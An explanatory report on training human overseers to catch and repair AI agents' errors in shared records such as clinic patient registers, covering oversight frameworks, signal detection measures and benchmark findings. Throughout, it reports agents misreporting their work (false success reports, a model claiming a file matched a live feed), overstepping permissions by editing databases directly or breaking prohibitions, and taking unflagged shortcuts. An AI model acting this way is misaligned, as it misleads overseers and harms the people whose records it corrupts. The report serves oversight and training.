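# Training human overseers to review and correct AI agents acting on shared records

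## What overseers of AI agents in shared records do

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps and can act on other software, for instance by writing to a database. Organisations have begun to let agents add, change, merge and delete entries in shared records, such as patient files, customer accounts and stock counts, which several people or systems read, rely on and may change. An overseer is a person responsible for reviewing the agent's changes, correcting them and stopping the agent if needed. Overseer training covers what the agent's mistakes look like, how to check for them and how to repair a record, all of which overseers have to learn before starting. It also includes the practice and testing that maintain these skills afterwards. The subject is new, and most of what researchers know about it comes from related work such as clinical documentation, process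 control, code review and baggage screening.

### What an agent does to a record

Most current agents are built around a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. The model turns a goal into steps and uses tools, which are connections to other software, to carry them out. The tools largely determine how much harm an agent can do. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), notes that an agent that can write to a database can affect it, while one that can only read it cannot. Some agents have no special connection to the database and instead click and type on the screen as a clerk would, so they can do roughly whatever a clerk at that computer could do.

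Passi and Singh (2026) argue in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study for the research institute Data & Society, that AI agents differ from older software that wrote to databases because people now delegate the judgment about which procedure to follow as well as the action itself. A script that merges files with identical insurance numbers applies only that rule, whereas an agent told to merge duplicates has to decide file by file what counts as a duplicate.

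In an invented example, a network of clinics shares one patient register, which an AI agent maintains. The agent merges duplicate files, updates contact details from incoming forms and messages, and closes referrals that look finished. It makes 1,000 changes a day, and ten of them are wrong. If nobody catches any, that adds up to 200 wrong changes in a month of twenty working days. One might replace a father's phone number with his daughter's. Another might close a referral because the appointment took place, although the specialist had asked for a second visit.

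Mistaken merges are the hardest errors to correct. Suppose that two women named Anna Berg, born on the same day, attend different clinics, and on Monday morning the agent merges their files. One of them is allergic to penicillin. By noon the laboratory's system has copied the merged file. On Tuesday a doctor treating the other Anna sees the allergy and prescribes a second-choice antibiotic. On Wednesday a nurse adds a blood pressure reading. When somebody notices the mistake on Thursday, simply undoing the merge would delete the nurse's reading or leave it in the wrong woman's file, and would not correct the laboratory's copy or the prescription.

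The wrong entry stays in the record, looks like the correct entries around it, and gets copied and edited. If a chatbot had instead told a receptionist that the two Annas were one person, the receptionist could have doubted it, and the mistake would have ended with the conversation unless someone acted on it. IMDA describes a similar error spreading through a supply chain, where one invented inventory figure leads later steps to order far too much or too little stock. IMDA also warns that a change is hard to reverse once it has triggered an obligation to an outside party, such as a contract or a sale.

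### Three points at which a person can check

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) gives two reasons why testing an agent thoroughly beforehand is not enough. Developers build agents to be flexible, so nobody can list every sequence of actions and every failure in advance. Testing behaviour over many steps also takes far more resources than testing single answers. A person therefore has to check the agent during use, and there are three places to do it.

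With approval before the change, the software writes nothing until the overseer agrees. Of the three, only this one can keep a wrong entry out of the register altogether. But at half a minute each, reviewing 1,000 changes would take an overseer eight hours and twenty minutes, a full working day, and they would be right to approve 99 of every 100.

In review after the change, the overseer checks changes the agent has already made to the register, either all of them or a sample. A random sample of 100 takes under an hour to review and contains, on average, one of the day's ten wrong changes, so the other nine stay in the register. The sample also lets the clinics estimate how often the agent errs, and it may reveal a recurring mistake, but by then a doctor may have acted on a wrong entry.

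The last option is to involve the overseer only in exceptions. The agent works alone until a rule, or the agent itself, refers a case to a person. Such a case might be two files with different blood groups or a match with a low confidence score. This option takes the least time, but it depends on the trigger catching the cases that need review. The two Anna Bergs share a name and a birth date, so their merge may well look like an easy case and go through without review.

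IMDA describes four levels of human involvement that combine these options. At the strictest level, a person approves every action. At the second, a person approves significant steps, such as writing to a database. At the third, a person's approval is needed only at critical steps, such as deleting a database, or when there is a failure. At the loosest level, a person observes and may audit the agent's actions afterwards.

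Organisations can also choose a different level for each kind of change. Dayos, an automation company whose case IMDA reports, did this when it handed its internal IT requests to an agent. The company scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a cross-section every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer must sign it off. The agent is not allowed to handle the remaining 10%, which include changes to security and permissions. The clinics could sort changes to their register in the same way, with contact details in the first group and merges in the second. IMDA reports the licence fees that Dayos saved but not the number of errors that the audits found,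 so it is hard to judge how well the sorting works.

### The four tasks

Wherever the check takes place, the overseer's job comes down to four tasks.

The overseer has to notice when a change is wrong, which is seldom possible from the new entry alone, since the daughter's phone number is also a valid phone number. The overseer has to compare the entry with another source, such as the form the patient filled in, the two files as they were before the merge, or the specialist's letter.

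Then the overseer has to find the extent of the error. They check which people and systems have read or copied the entry, and they look for other changes with the same cause. If the agent misread one column of a form, it probably did so for every patient who used that form. Both searches depend on the change log, which records who or what changed each entry, when, and from what to what.

Correcting an agent's error means restoring the correct content without removing what people have properly added since, and telling anyone who has already relied on the error.

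The overseer may also have to *stop or report the agent*. One wrong phone number hardly justifies halting an agent that makes 1,000 changes a day, but five bad merges with the same cause in one morning probably do. An overseer without the authority to halt the agent needs to know who has it and how to reach that person quickly.

Someone who is good at one of these tasks is not necessarily good at the others. A reviewer who is good at spotting errors but has never read a change log may correct Anna Berg's file and leave the error in the laboratory's copy.

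### What the job requires besides skill

Training cannot help if the overseer's job is impossible to do. Passi and Singh name four conditions for effective oversight. *Knowledge* is an adequate understanding of what the agent can do, its limits and how it fails. *Observation* is seeing enough of what it does, including intermediate steps. *Control* is the power to direct it, for instance by limiting its access to data or requiring confirmation for certain actions. *Timely intervention* is pausing the agent, redirecting it or rolling back its work before errors compound, and it depends on the other three. In the systems they looked at, Passi and Singh found that builders favoured intervention, and sometimes control, over knowledge and observation. They attribute this partly to the fact that a confirmation button takes much less work to build than a record of the agent's work that a person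 can follow.

The fieldwork took place in a computational biology laboratory, where a team gives agents ordinary research tasks and checks the results. In one task, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged the speeds for each fly and then averaged across the flies. Instead, it used a single fly to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly's speeds were close to the group's, so the answer fell within the tolerance and passed. The team discovered the shortcut only when it reviewed the agent's steps.

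The same thing can easily happen in a register. An agent that matches files on name and birth date alone will usually merge them correctly, and an overseer who looks only at the merged files will see nothing wrong until a case like the two Annas comes up. The team also described a hazard that arises because some programming languages count from zero and others from one. An agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one position while the chart still looks plausible. In a register, that error would give each patient the phone number of the next patient on the list.

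The laboratory team, though, had a reference answer for each task and could study a run after it had finished. A clerk in a clinic's back office with half a minute per change has neither advantage. The fly case is good evidence that right-looking results can come from wrong methods, but it doesn't show how often they do.

More information alone does not solve the problem of observation. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Better displays may also help less than hoped. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found that people checking a wordy step-by-step display missed small but important errors. When a new interface spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, participants found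 errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change.

Training can give overseers knowledge and teach them where to look, but it cannot give them control or the time to check. Passi and Singh therefore ask organisations that deploy agents to assign oversight only to people who have the time, training, authority and relevant expertise to do it. They warn that an overseer without these becomes a "moral crumple zone", someone who absorbs the blame for failures that others shaped.

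### Who asks for training

Singapore's government launched the first version of its framework for agentic AI on 22 January 2026. The launch statement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (Ministry of Digital Development and Information, 2026), gives updating a customer database as an example of a change that risks unauthorised or erroneous actions. IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it on 5 June.

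The framework gives organisations fairly specific guidance on training topics. IMDA tells them to audit overseers' approvals and to train overseers to identify common failures, such as inconsistent reasoning or reliance on an outdated policy. Any course should include IMDA's caution that an agent's written reasoning may not faithfully explain what it did. Overseers also need the expertise to judge the work itself, refreshers on common mistakes, and enough practice at the underlying job to do it by hand when the agent is out of service. IMDA leaves organisations to decide how to teach all this, for how long and to what standard. The recruitment software firm X0PA, one company in the framework, trains its users to recognise specific weaknesses, such as the agent's misreading of unusual career paths.

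In the European Union, Article 4 of the AI Act used to require providers (who develop AI systems and put them on the market) and deployers (who use them in their work) to ensure the AI literacy of their staff. Since 27 July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has required them only to take measures to "support the development of AI literacy". They need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The legislators said the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular. A clinic network that runs a sensible course would therefore seem to comply even if its staff still cannot spot a bad merge afterwards.

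Articles 14 and 26 go further, but only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and an agent that tidies a patient register may fall outside that class. Under Article 14, in the European Commission's consolidated text, providers must supply a high-risk system so that overseers can understand its capacities and limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence. These requirements cover three of the four tasks in some form, but none is specifically about finding how far an error has spread.

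Article 26, also in the European Commission's version, has the Act's plainest training rule, which requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them. Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, which helps trace errors, although a bad merge can easily go unnoticed for longer.

The 2026 amendment kept the wording of both articles but changed the dates from which they apply. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because of the product legislation listed in Annex I. Some high-risk systems intended for public authorities do not have to comply until 2 August 2030, mainly those in use before the rules began to apply.

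*From chat to act*, a review of AI agents in rheumatology written by doctors, similarly calls for clinics to specify which actions an agent may take alone and which need human approval. It also calls for training health professionals to recognise an agent's limits and step in.

### The missing trial

None of these bodies could point to a proven course. A search of the preprint server arXiv for papers from June 2025 on, and one of the medical index PubMed from January 2025 on, found no controlled trial of training for people who oversee agents in live record systems. The searches may have missed a trial, or a company may have run one without publishing it, but the gap fits the wider field. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, controlled studies of oversight have mostly used artificial verification tasks, and research on how people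 oversee AI in real settings is only beginning.

Trials in live records are possible. In *Implementation outcomes of AI documentation support in routine clinical practice*, Heilmeyer, Lyssenko and colleagues (2026) followed 27 eye clinicians in Freiburg for a year while some of them used an AI tool that suggested conclusions for discharge letters. One outcome was the number of revisions a letter needed after a senior physician checked it. The trial tested the tool and did not train the senior physicians, but a trial of training could use a similar measure.

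For now, the evidence on training has to come from people who check other things, such as baggage screeners, and it probably carries over unevenly. Noticing a wrong merge among hundreds of good ones is a lot like noticing a bag with a knife in it among hundreds of harmless ones. But an overseer also has to find out which other records the error has been copied into, and screeners have no similar task.

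## How overseers miss errors

An overseer can let a wrong change through by not checking the evidence, or by checking it and siding with the agent anyway. The first error can result from complacency, which means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. Siding with the agent against the evidence is called automation bias, a term from 1990s research on aircraft cockpits.

An overseer of the clinics' register who has seen three weeks of correct merges may start approving each one after a glance at the name. This is complacency, because a mistake that happens once a month could easily not have appeared yet. Light checking isn't always complacent, and sampling one in ten phone number updates may be quite sensible if a wrong number rarely causes more than a misdirected call. An overseer with automation bias looks at the evidence but trusts the agent over it. They might read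 a specialist's letter requesting a second visit, then read the agent's note that the appointment took place, and close the referral because they assume the agent knew something the letter left out.

The closed referral is a commission error, in which a person follows a machine's incorrect output. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not point it out. The merge of the two Anna Bergs led to an omission error because no alert appeared and so the overseer never compared their files. Practice in questioning the agent's proposals should help against commission errors, but it probably helps much less against omission errors, where the overseer has to look for problems without a prompt.

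### Skill and threshold

An overseer may miss errors because they cannot tell right changes from wrong ones, or because they can but hesitate to object. A count of missed errors cannot separate these two causes, but signal detection theory can. Engineers and psychologists developed the theory for problems such as reading radar screens. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task.

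According to the theory, every change gives the overseer some amount of evidence that it is wrong, such as an odd date or an address that does not match. Wrong changes give more of it on average, but the two groups overlap, because some correct changes look odd and some wrong ones look fine. The overseer objects when the evidence passes a personal threshold. The catch rate, H, is the share of wrong changes that the overseer identifies as wrong, and the false alarm rate, F, is the share of correct changes that the overseer marks as wrong. Two formulas turn these rates into measures of skill and threshold:

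d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. So z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is about 0.84 and z(0.2) is about −0.84. Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the average wrong change and the average correct change as the overseer perceives them. An overseer who guesses has a d' of zero. The criterion, c, is the position of the overseer's threshold. When c is zero, the threshold is halfway between the two averages, and a higher c means the overseer needs more evidence to object.

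Two hypothetical overseers, Marta and Jonas, each review the same 1,000 changes, ten of which are wrong. Marta catches 80% of the wrong changes and also objects to 20% of the correct ones. Jonas catches 50% and objects to 4.5%. The last row of the table shows Jonas after training that raised his d' to 2.5 without changing his threshold.

| Overseer | H | F | d' | c | Wrong changes caught, of 10 | Correct changes flagged, of 990 |
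|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marta | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.68 | 0 | 8 | 198 |
| Jonas | 0.50 | 0.045 | 1.70 | 0.85 | 5 | 45 |
| Jonas, more skilled | 0.66 | 0.018 | 2.50 | 0.85 | 6 or 7 | 18 |

Marta and Jonas are equally good at telling wrong changes from correct ones, with a d' of about 1.7 each, but Jonas needs far more evidence before he objects, so he catches fewer errors. A manager who saw only their catch rates would send Jonas on a course in recognising errors, although he needs it no more than Marta does.

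Jonas should not necessarily adopt Marta's threshold either. If every objection leads to a five-minute second look, her 206 objections take about 17 hours and his 50 take about four. Her threshold may well be worth the extra time for merges of patient files, but almost certainly not for phone numbers.

Training may therefore have to change the overseer's skill (d') or threshold (c), which call for different teaching. Practice in comparing files should raise d'. Explaining the harm a missed merge can do, or assuring overseers that nobody will blame them for a false alarm, should lower c. A general warning that agents make mistakes might only lower c, which would raise both catches and false alarms. A course that measured only the catch rate could then look successful without improving skill, since an overseer with no skill can catch every error by objecting to every change.

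Overseers can also have low sensitivity because of what the screen shows them. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a person's ability to notice the cues that reveal a problem matters only if those cues are accessible, observable and timely. Somebody on their first day might spot the mistake if the two original Berg files were side by side on the screen.

The formulas assume that the evidence varies as much among wrong changes as among correct ones. *The More the Better?* (2026), which uses the same measures to compare AI systems on a financial review task, points out that a single pair of rates is not enough to test this assumption. The formulas also fail when either rate is exactly 0 or 1, which happens easily in a short test.

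Advice from a machine can shift a person's threshold without affecting their skill. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people to judge whether a particular theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some worked alone. Others saw a yes-or-no recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, in some cases with an explanation. Another group could explore the evidence with the AI's help but got no recommendation.

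Sensitivity (d') did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to say a theme was present than people who worked alone. Their decision threshold (c) was lower by 0.19 with a bare recommendation and by 0.34 with a recommendation and an explanation. The group without recommendations had roughly the same threshold as people who worked alone, and averaged 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for the group given a bare recommendation. Participants who knew more about this kind of task had higher sensitivity but no different threshold.

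Declaring that a word puzzle has a theme resembles agreeing that two files in a register belong to one person. An agent's proposal to merge the files may therefore lead even an overseer who knows them well to accept the match on less evidence. However, the study tested members of the public on 20 word puzzles, so the effect may not carry over to a clinic.

### People checking agents

The closest evidence on agents comes from three Microsoft Research studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser.

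In the opening study, participants ran tasks themselves. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 final answers were wrong. In six cases the agent had not found the youth price and had estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three reached the correct answer.

In the next study, the researchers gave people finished answers and three kinds of summary. Participants recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% of the time with a checklist of the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the summaries, so the comparison is rough. People often said they accepted wrong answers because the agent's process looked reasonable. Merging files after "comparing name, birth date and clinic history" also sounds reasonable,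 and an overseer could agree with every step of that description and still approve the Berg merge.

The final study tested the new interface with 12 new people, who judged four answers with it and four with the old display. Half of the answers were wrong. Accuracy was 73% with the old display and 77% with the new one. People who found an error took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the old display. People who missed an error were more confident in their verdict with the new interface, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale, up from 3.6.

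The reported averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with the old display and 13 of 24 with the new one, so the new display did not improve the catch rate. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from false alarms, which fell from two to none. With the old display, H was about 0.54 and F about 0.08, for a d' of about 1.5 and a c of about 0.64, which is closer to Jonas than to Marta. The counts are small, and the conditions were easier than in a clinic's back office. Half the answers were wrong, and reviewers generally miss more when errors are rare. Participants also had about five minutes for each answer.

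Experts checking a different sort of AI were similarly reluctant to object. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with teaching experience rated 12 teaching videos and then looked at an AI judge's scores for the same videos. The researchers had replaced some of the scores with wrong ones, which left 26 usable planted errors. They told the experts to verify the scores and not copy them, but did not mention the planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct scores, which gives a d' of about 1.1 and a c of about 0.7. They were somewhat less able than Marta and Jonas to tell correct work from errors, and nearly as reluctant to object as Jonas.

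Software developers have supervised agents in their daily work for longer than most people. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at the same company. Their descriptions of reviewing an agent's finished work included four shortcuts.

- Developers took the agent's plan as proof of what it had done. Having agreed on a plan beforehand, some checked the plan and skipped the steps in between.
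- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Several of them pointed out that this works only as well as the tests do.
- They skimmed outputs, summaries and the agent's stated reasons for anything that looked off.
- They trusted the agent most where they knew least, for instance when it used a software library they had never worked with.

The same shortcuts can occur when people review an agent's changes to a register. An overseer may approve a batch of merges because the agent planned to merge only files with matching insurance numbers, without checking whether it did. The database may accept every new phone number because each has the right number of digits, even when the daughter's number is in the father's file. A clerk may approve a change to a diagnosis code because the agent seems to know more about diagnosis codes than the clerk does. One developer also trusted a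 result more when two different agents agreed on it, which is sensible if the agents err independently, but agents that share a flaw may agree on the same wrong result.

The developers had little choice but to adopt these shortcuts, given the volume of the agents' work, and in small, well-tested tasks the shortcuts may do little harm. Interviews cannot measure how many errors got through, but they suggest that a course might start by showing overseers a case in which the plan was sound, the automatic checks passed and the entry was still wrong.

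### Clinicians and machine suggestions

Biro and colleagues tested how well doctors catch errors in AI-drafted text in a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore and Washington area reviewed 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. For each flawed draft, at least 13 doctors missed the error, and the average doctor missed two thirds of the errors. Only one doctor addressed all four. The clinical reference service Epocrates reports that 35 to 45% of the flawed drafts were sent unedited.

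In the survey afterwards, 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use. The doctors caught about a third of the errors, but their false alarm rate cannot be calculated, because a doctor who rewords a correct draft may simply prefer other words. The results therefore cannot show whether the doctors were unable to see the errors or did not look hard enough, which a trainer would need to know.

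Organisations are most likely to rely on overseers' experience in the underlying job to protect against missed errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the readers a reason to trust them. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced readers categorised about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers categorised about 82% and 46% correctly. Experience helped a good deal, but very experienced readers still got more than half of the mammograms wrong after a wrong suggestion.

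Sánchez regards simulated reading experiments as grounds for a hypothesis more than as proof. Comparing right and wrong suggestions also does not tell us how often the same readers would have erred with no suggestion. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* provides part of that baseline. Nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without AI markings, some of which wrongly flagged harmless features as suspected aneurysms. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the wrongly flagged cases as unremarkable without the AI and 23% with it. The rate fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers.

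Novices were easily misled in both experiments, but the results differ on whether long experience prevents this. Each percentage in the aneurysm study is based on only 30 ratings, so the unchanged figure for the most experienced readers could partly be due to chance. A clinic network would take a risk by assuming that its most senior records clerk needs no training to review an AI agent's work.

People may still do better with the machine than without it. Sánchez also reviews a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, in which screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Automation bias works against such gains, and the harm it does depends on how often the machine is wrong.

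### When review does remove errors

Human review of drafted clinical notes has a better record, and the usual evidence is a single pair of figures. In *For the record*, a review of AI tools that write up consultations, O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) state that human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Because the passage is about how clinicians edit and approve drafts, readers might assume that clinicians achieved the whole reduction.

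*Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) followed 217 notes that doctors at two American health organisations had dictated in 2016. Speech recognition software produced the first versions, and 138 (63.6%) contained at least one clinically significant error. After professional transcriptionists edited the text, 32 notes (14.7%) had such an error. After the doctors reviewed and signed their notes, 17 (7.8%) still did.

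Most of the improvement came from the transcriptionists, who cut the number of clinically significant errors from 468 to 41, or by about 91%. The doctors cut it from 41 to 21, or by about half, even though they had dictated the notes themselves. One plausible reason is that correcting text against a recording is a transcriptionist's whole job, while a doctor typically signs a note between other tasks, in this study after a median of 23 hours. The doctors also had few errors left to find, and the easy ones had presumably been fixed. For the clinics, the transcriptionists' result is the encouraging one, because an overseer can also check a record against a source, such as the patient's form.

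Speech recognition errors were also easier to see than many errors that current AI systems make. When the software transcribed "serial" as "cereal", a reader could tell from the sentence that the word was wrong. Large language models write fluent sentences even when those sentences are false.

*Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) surveyed doctors, nurses and public health specialists at a Romanian hospital, and 126 of the 315 people invited gave usable answers. Of these, 56 used tools such as ChatGPT for clinical documents at least once a week. They estimated that they verified an average of 70% of the outputs line by line, and 36 of the 56 (64%) had at some point come across an error that could have affected a patient.

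People who trusted the accuracy of these tools more reported checking less, though the correlation was moderate (−0.31). Complacency may explain this, with high trust leading to less checking, but people who check little may also see few errors and so keep their trust. Self-reports probably overstate how much people check, and the 64% can only include errors that somebody noticed.

The errors people miss are often omissions. O'Kane and colleagues cite estimates that AI systems invent content in about 1.5% of the sentences in a note and leave out clinically relevant content from about 3.5% of the sentences in the transcript. Omissions may be especially hard to find because the reviewer has to notice that something is absent. They are even harder to find in a patient register. If a form mentions a new allergy and the agent fails to record it, the change log has no entry for the allergy, so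 an overseer who reads the whole log will still not see it.

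## Teaching overseers what agent errors look like

A general warning about mistakes may only lead overseers to flag more of an agent's changes, without helping them tell the wrong ones from the right ones. They have to learn which mistakes an agent makes in a register and where to find the evidence that exposes each one. The table lists eight agent errors that research has reported repeatedly, with an invented example of each from the clinics' register.

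| Error | Example from the register | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Right change on the wrong record | The agent puts Erik Holm's new address in the file of another Erik Holm, who is 30 years younger | The birth date on the form |
| Wrong merge | The agent merges the files of the two Anna Bergs | The two files before the merge, with different insurance numbers |
| Invented or stale value | A patient leaves the phone field blank, and the agent fills in a number from a 2019 letter | The blank field, and the date on the letter |
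| Outdated rule | The agent closes a referral after the appointment, although since May the clinics have kept referrals open until the specialist confirms | The rule in force on the day of the change |
| Required step left out | The agent changes a child's address without asking a guardian to confirm | The lack of a confirmation dated before the change |
| Unrequested side change | While updating a phone number, the agent resets the patient's language to the default | Two changed fields in the change log, when the patient asked for one |
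| Action beyond permission | The agent may only propose changes to allergies, but it deletes one | The agent's name beside the deletion in the change log |
| False report of success | The agent reports that it recorded a new allergy | The lack of any such entry in the change log |

The patient's file looks normal in all eight cases, so a course that only shows examples of bad entries would teach little. The course should pair each entry with the document that reveals the error.

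The categories overlap, and an overseer does not need to sort every mistake into the right one, but knowing the cause helps the overseer find how far an error extends. If the agent mixed up two men named Erik Holm, the damage may be limited to two files, but if it applied the old rule on referrals, every referral it has closed since May is suspect.

### How often agents make these errors

Researchers mostly use simulations to measure agents' work on records, because they then know what the database should contain at the end. In the widely used tau-bench, an agent serves a simulated customer of a shop or an airline and must follow company rules while changing orders and bookings. According to *Counsel* (2026), the test compares the final database with a known correct one and checks that the agent gave the customer any required information. *FraudBench* (2026) describes two successors. In tau²-bench,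 the customer can also operate software. In tau-Knowledge, the agent works for a bank with roughly 700 internal documents, where even strong models scored low.

Scores on such tests need careful interpretation. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) points out that in some tau-bench tasks the agent should refuse the request and leave the database unchanged. An agent that does nothing therefore passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks.

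For customer records, *CRMArena-Pro* (2025) reported that leading agents completed about 58% of tasks when they got everything in one message and about 35% when the task required a conversation. Newer systems seem to do considerably better, although the tests differ. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested 16 systems on 555 tasks in areas such as retail, travel and customer support. A task succeeded only if it passed every check set for it, which could include the right actions in the right order, the right final entries and no forbidden changes. Success rates ranged from 64.3% to 83.6%, with Gemini 3.8 Flash the highest. Customer support was the hardest area, with an average success rate of 56%.

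Banerjee and colleagues also ran the tests three times. Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 85.5%, but it succeeded all three times on only 78.2% of the tasks. So an agent may get a request wrong today that it handled correctly last week, and overseers should not treat one good result as proof that the agent can do that job.

The clinics can't tell from these figures how many of their own agent's 1,000 daily changes are wrong, because the benchmarks are full of awkward cases and a single task may involve several changes. Scores are higher for medical records. MedAgentBench has 300 tasks based on clinical work, such as recording an observation or ordering a test. *Cura 1T* (2026) reports that its healthcare model passed 94.0% of them, compared with 93.7% for the strongest general model tested. Before the model was trained on these tasks, it typically failed by submitting an entry with a missing field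 or the wrong code, which the server rejected, so the error at least left a trace.

*Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) notes that the original MedAgentBench software never passes the agent's entries to the record server. It checks that the format is readable and then tells the agent that the entry succeeded. Over 1,000 runs, agents submitted 189 service requests and the server stored none of them. Scores from that version reflect only what agents tried to write, and overseers also need to know what was stored.

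The kinds of errors agents make are more useful for training than the total number of failures. *LedgerAgent* (2026) examined failures by agents handling service tasks for shops, airlines, telecom companies and telehealth providers. In 70.3% of failures the agent left out a required action, and in 20.4% it took the right kind of action with wrong details, such as an incorrect value. *STAGE-Claw* (2026) found missing, incomplete or misdirected entries in 95.4% of failed runs on tools such as calendars and email.

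Forbidden actions were less common. Banerjee and colleagues tested agents on 165 tasks in which they could break an explicit prohibition, for instance by changing a protected record. Agents did so in about 9% of 2,640 attempts. In another 24%, they broke no prohibition but failed to do the job properly.

Omissions do not appear in the change log, so overseers should also learn to start from the incoming forms, for example by taking ten and looking for each one in the register.

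### How the errors arise

When an agent makes a mistake about identity, the rest of the entry is often correct. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists cases from the airline part of tau-bench in which an agent bought the right ticket with the wrong payment card, once in a way it could not reverse. The models involved, including Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, are now more than a year old, but newer agents still have trouble here. About 70% of the failed runs in *STAGE-Claw* included what the paper calls trap and reconciliation failures, and it mentions difficulty with choosing the right source, matching entries to the right person or thing, and removing duplicates.

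An agent may also misjudge whether a form belongs to an existing record. In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, the consultant CJ Combs describes an agent that reads job forms for a cleaning company and either updates a record or adds a new one. Combs warns that the agent could overwrite a good record and distort the timeline that payouts depend on.

An agent may enter a wrong value because a user confidently supplied it. In one test in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), a finance worker pasted a line, supposedly from the treasury's data feed, that gave the approved dollar-to-euro rate as 0.88. The company's records stated that the approved rate for the period was 0.92 and that only the external feed could show a later change. GPT-5.6 Sol had a helper agent write 0.88 into the file, then told the user that the file matched the live feed. Across the experiment, the model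 gave in to a false claim and damaged correct work in about 35% of its runs. The researchers set out to mislead the agents, so everyday rates are presumably lower.

In the register, the equivalent is a patient's message saying that the doctor has taken penicillin off the allergy list. The message is evidence of what the patient believes. An overseer who compares the entry only with the message will approve the deletion, so overseers need to look for the doctor's note.

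Outdated rules can mislead overseers in a similar way, because the agent can point to a real document. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a test of agents in company settings, includes a task in which the agent must check a transfer policy before it sends members' data abroad. The agent read an old version of the policy. That version included an instruction to check the change log for amendments, and the agent could have opened the newer documents with the same tool. Of 36 runs on this task, 15 ended in harm. An overseer who opened the document the agent cited would have found that it supported the agent's action.

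Agents also seldom report the bad rules they notice. In a case from *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026), a coding agent often noticed that its instructions no longer matched the project, but only one final report mentioned the mismatch. No run in the whole study corrected the instructions, although nobody had asked for that. If the clinics' agent works from an old referral rule, reopening one referral fixes that error but not its cause, so the rule needs reporting too.

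Some required steps look complete when they are not. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a test of how well agents follow long company handbooks, describes agents that skipped a check and carried on as if it had passed, and others that ran the check and then acted against the result. One agent confirmed that an approval came from the finance controller, even though it had already retrieved a record showing that the account belonged to a junior analyst. A note that a guardian confirmed the change to the child's address in the table is therefore not enough, and the overseer should open the confirmation to see who sent it.

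An agent may exceed its permissions while trying to be helpful. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), one user describes an agent that mistook an upstream change for a one-off glitch and began to edit refund records directly in the database, bypassing the payment system. An agent that edited the register's database directly would also bypass any checks on the normal entry screen, such as a rule that a doctor must sign changes to allergies.

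Unrequested changes are a particular risk in long texts, such as care plans, because an agent may rewrite the whole text to alter one sentence. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested this with pairs of opposite edits. For example, a model might split an accounting ledger into files by category and then merge them back together. A perfect model would end up with the original document, so any difference would be damage. After ten pairs, or 20 edits, the three best models had damaged an average of 25% of the content, and the average across all 19 models was 50%.

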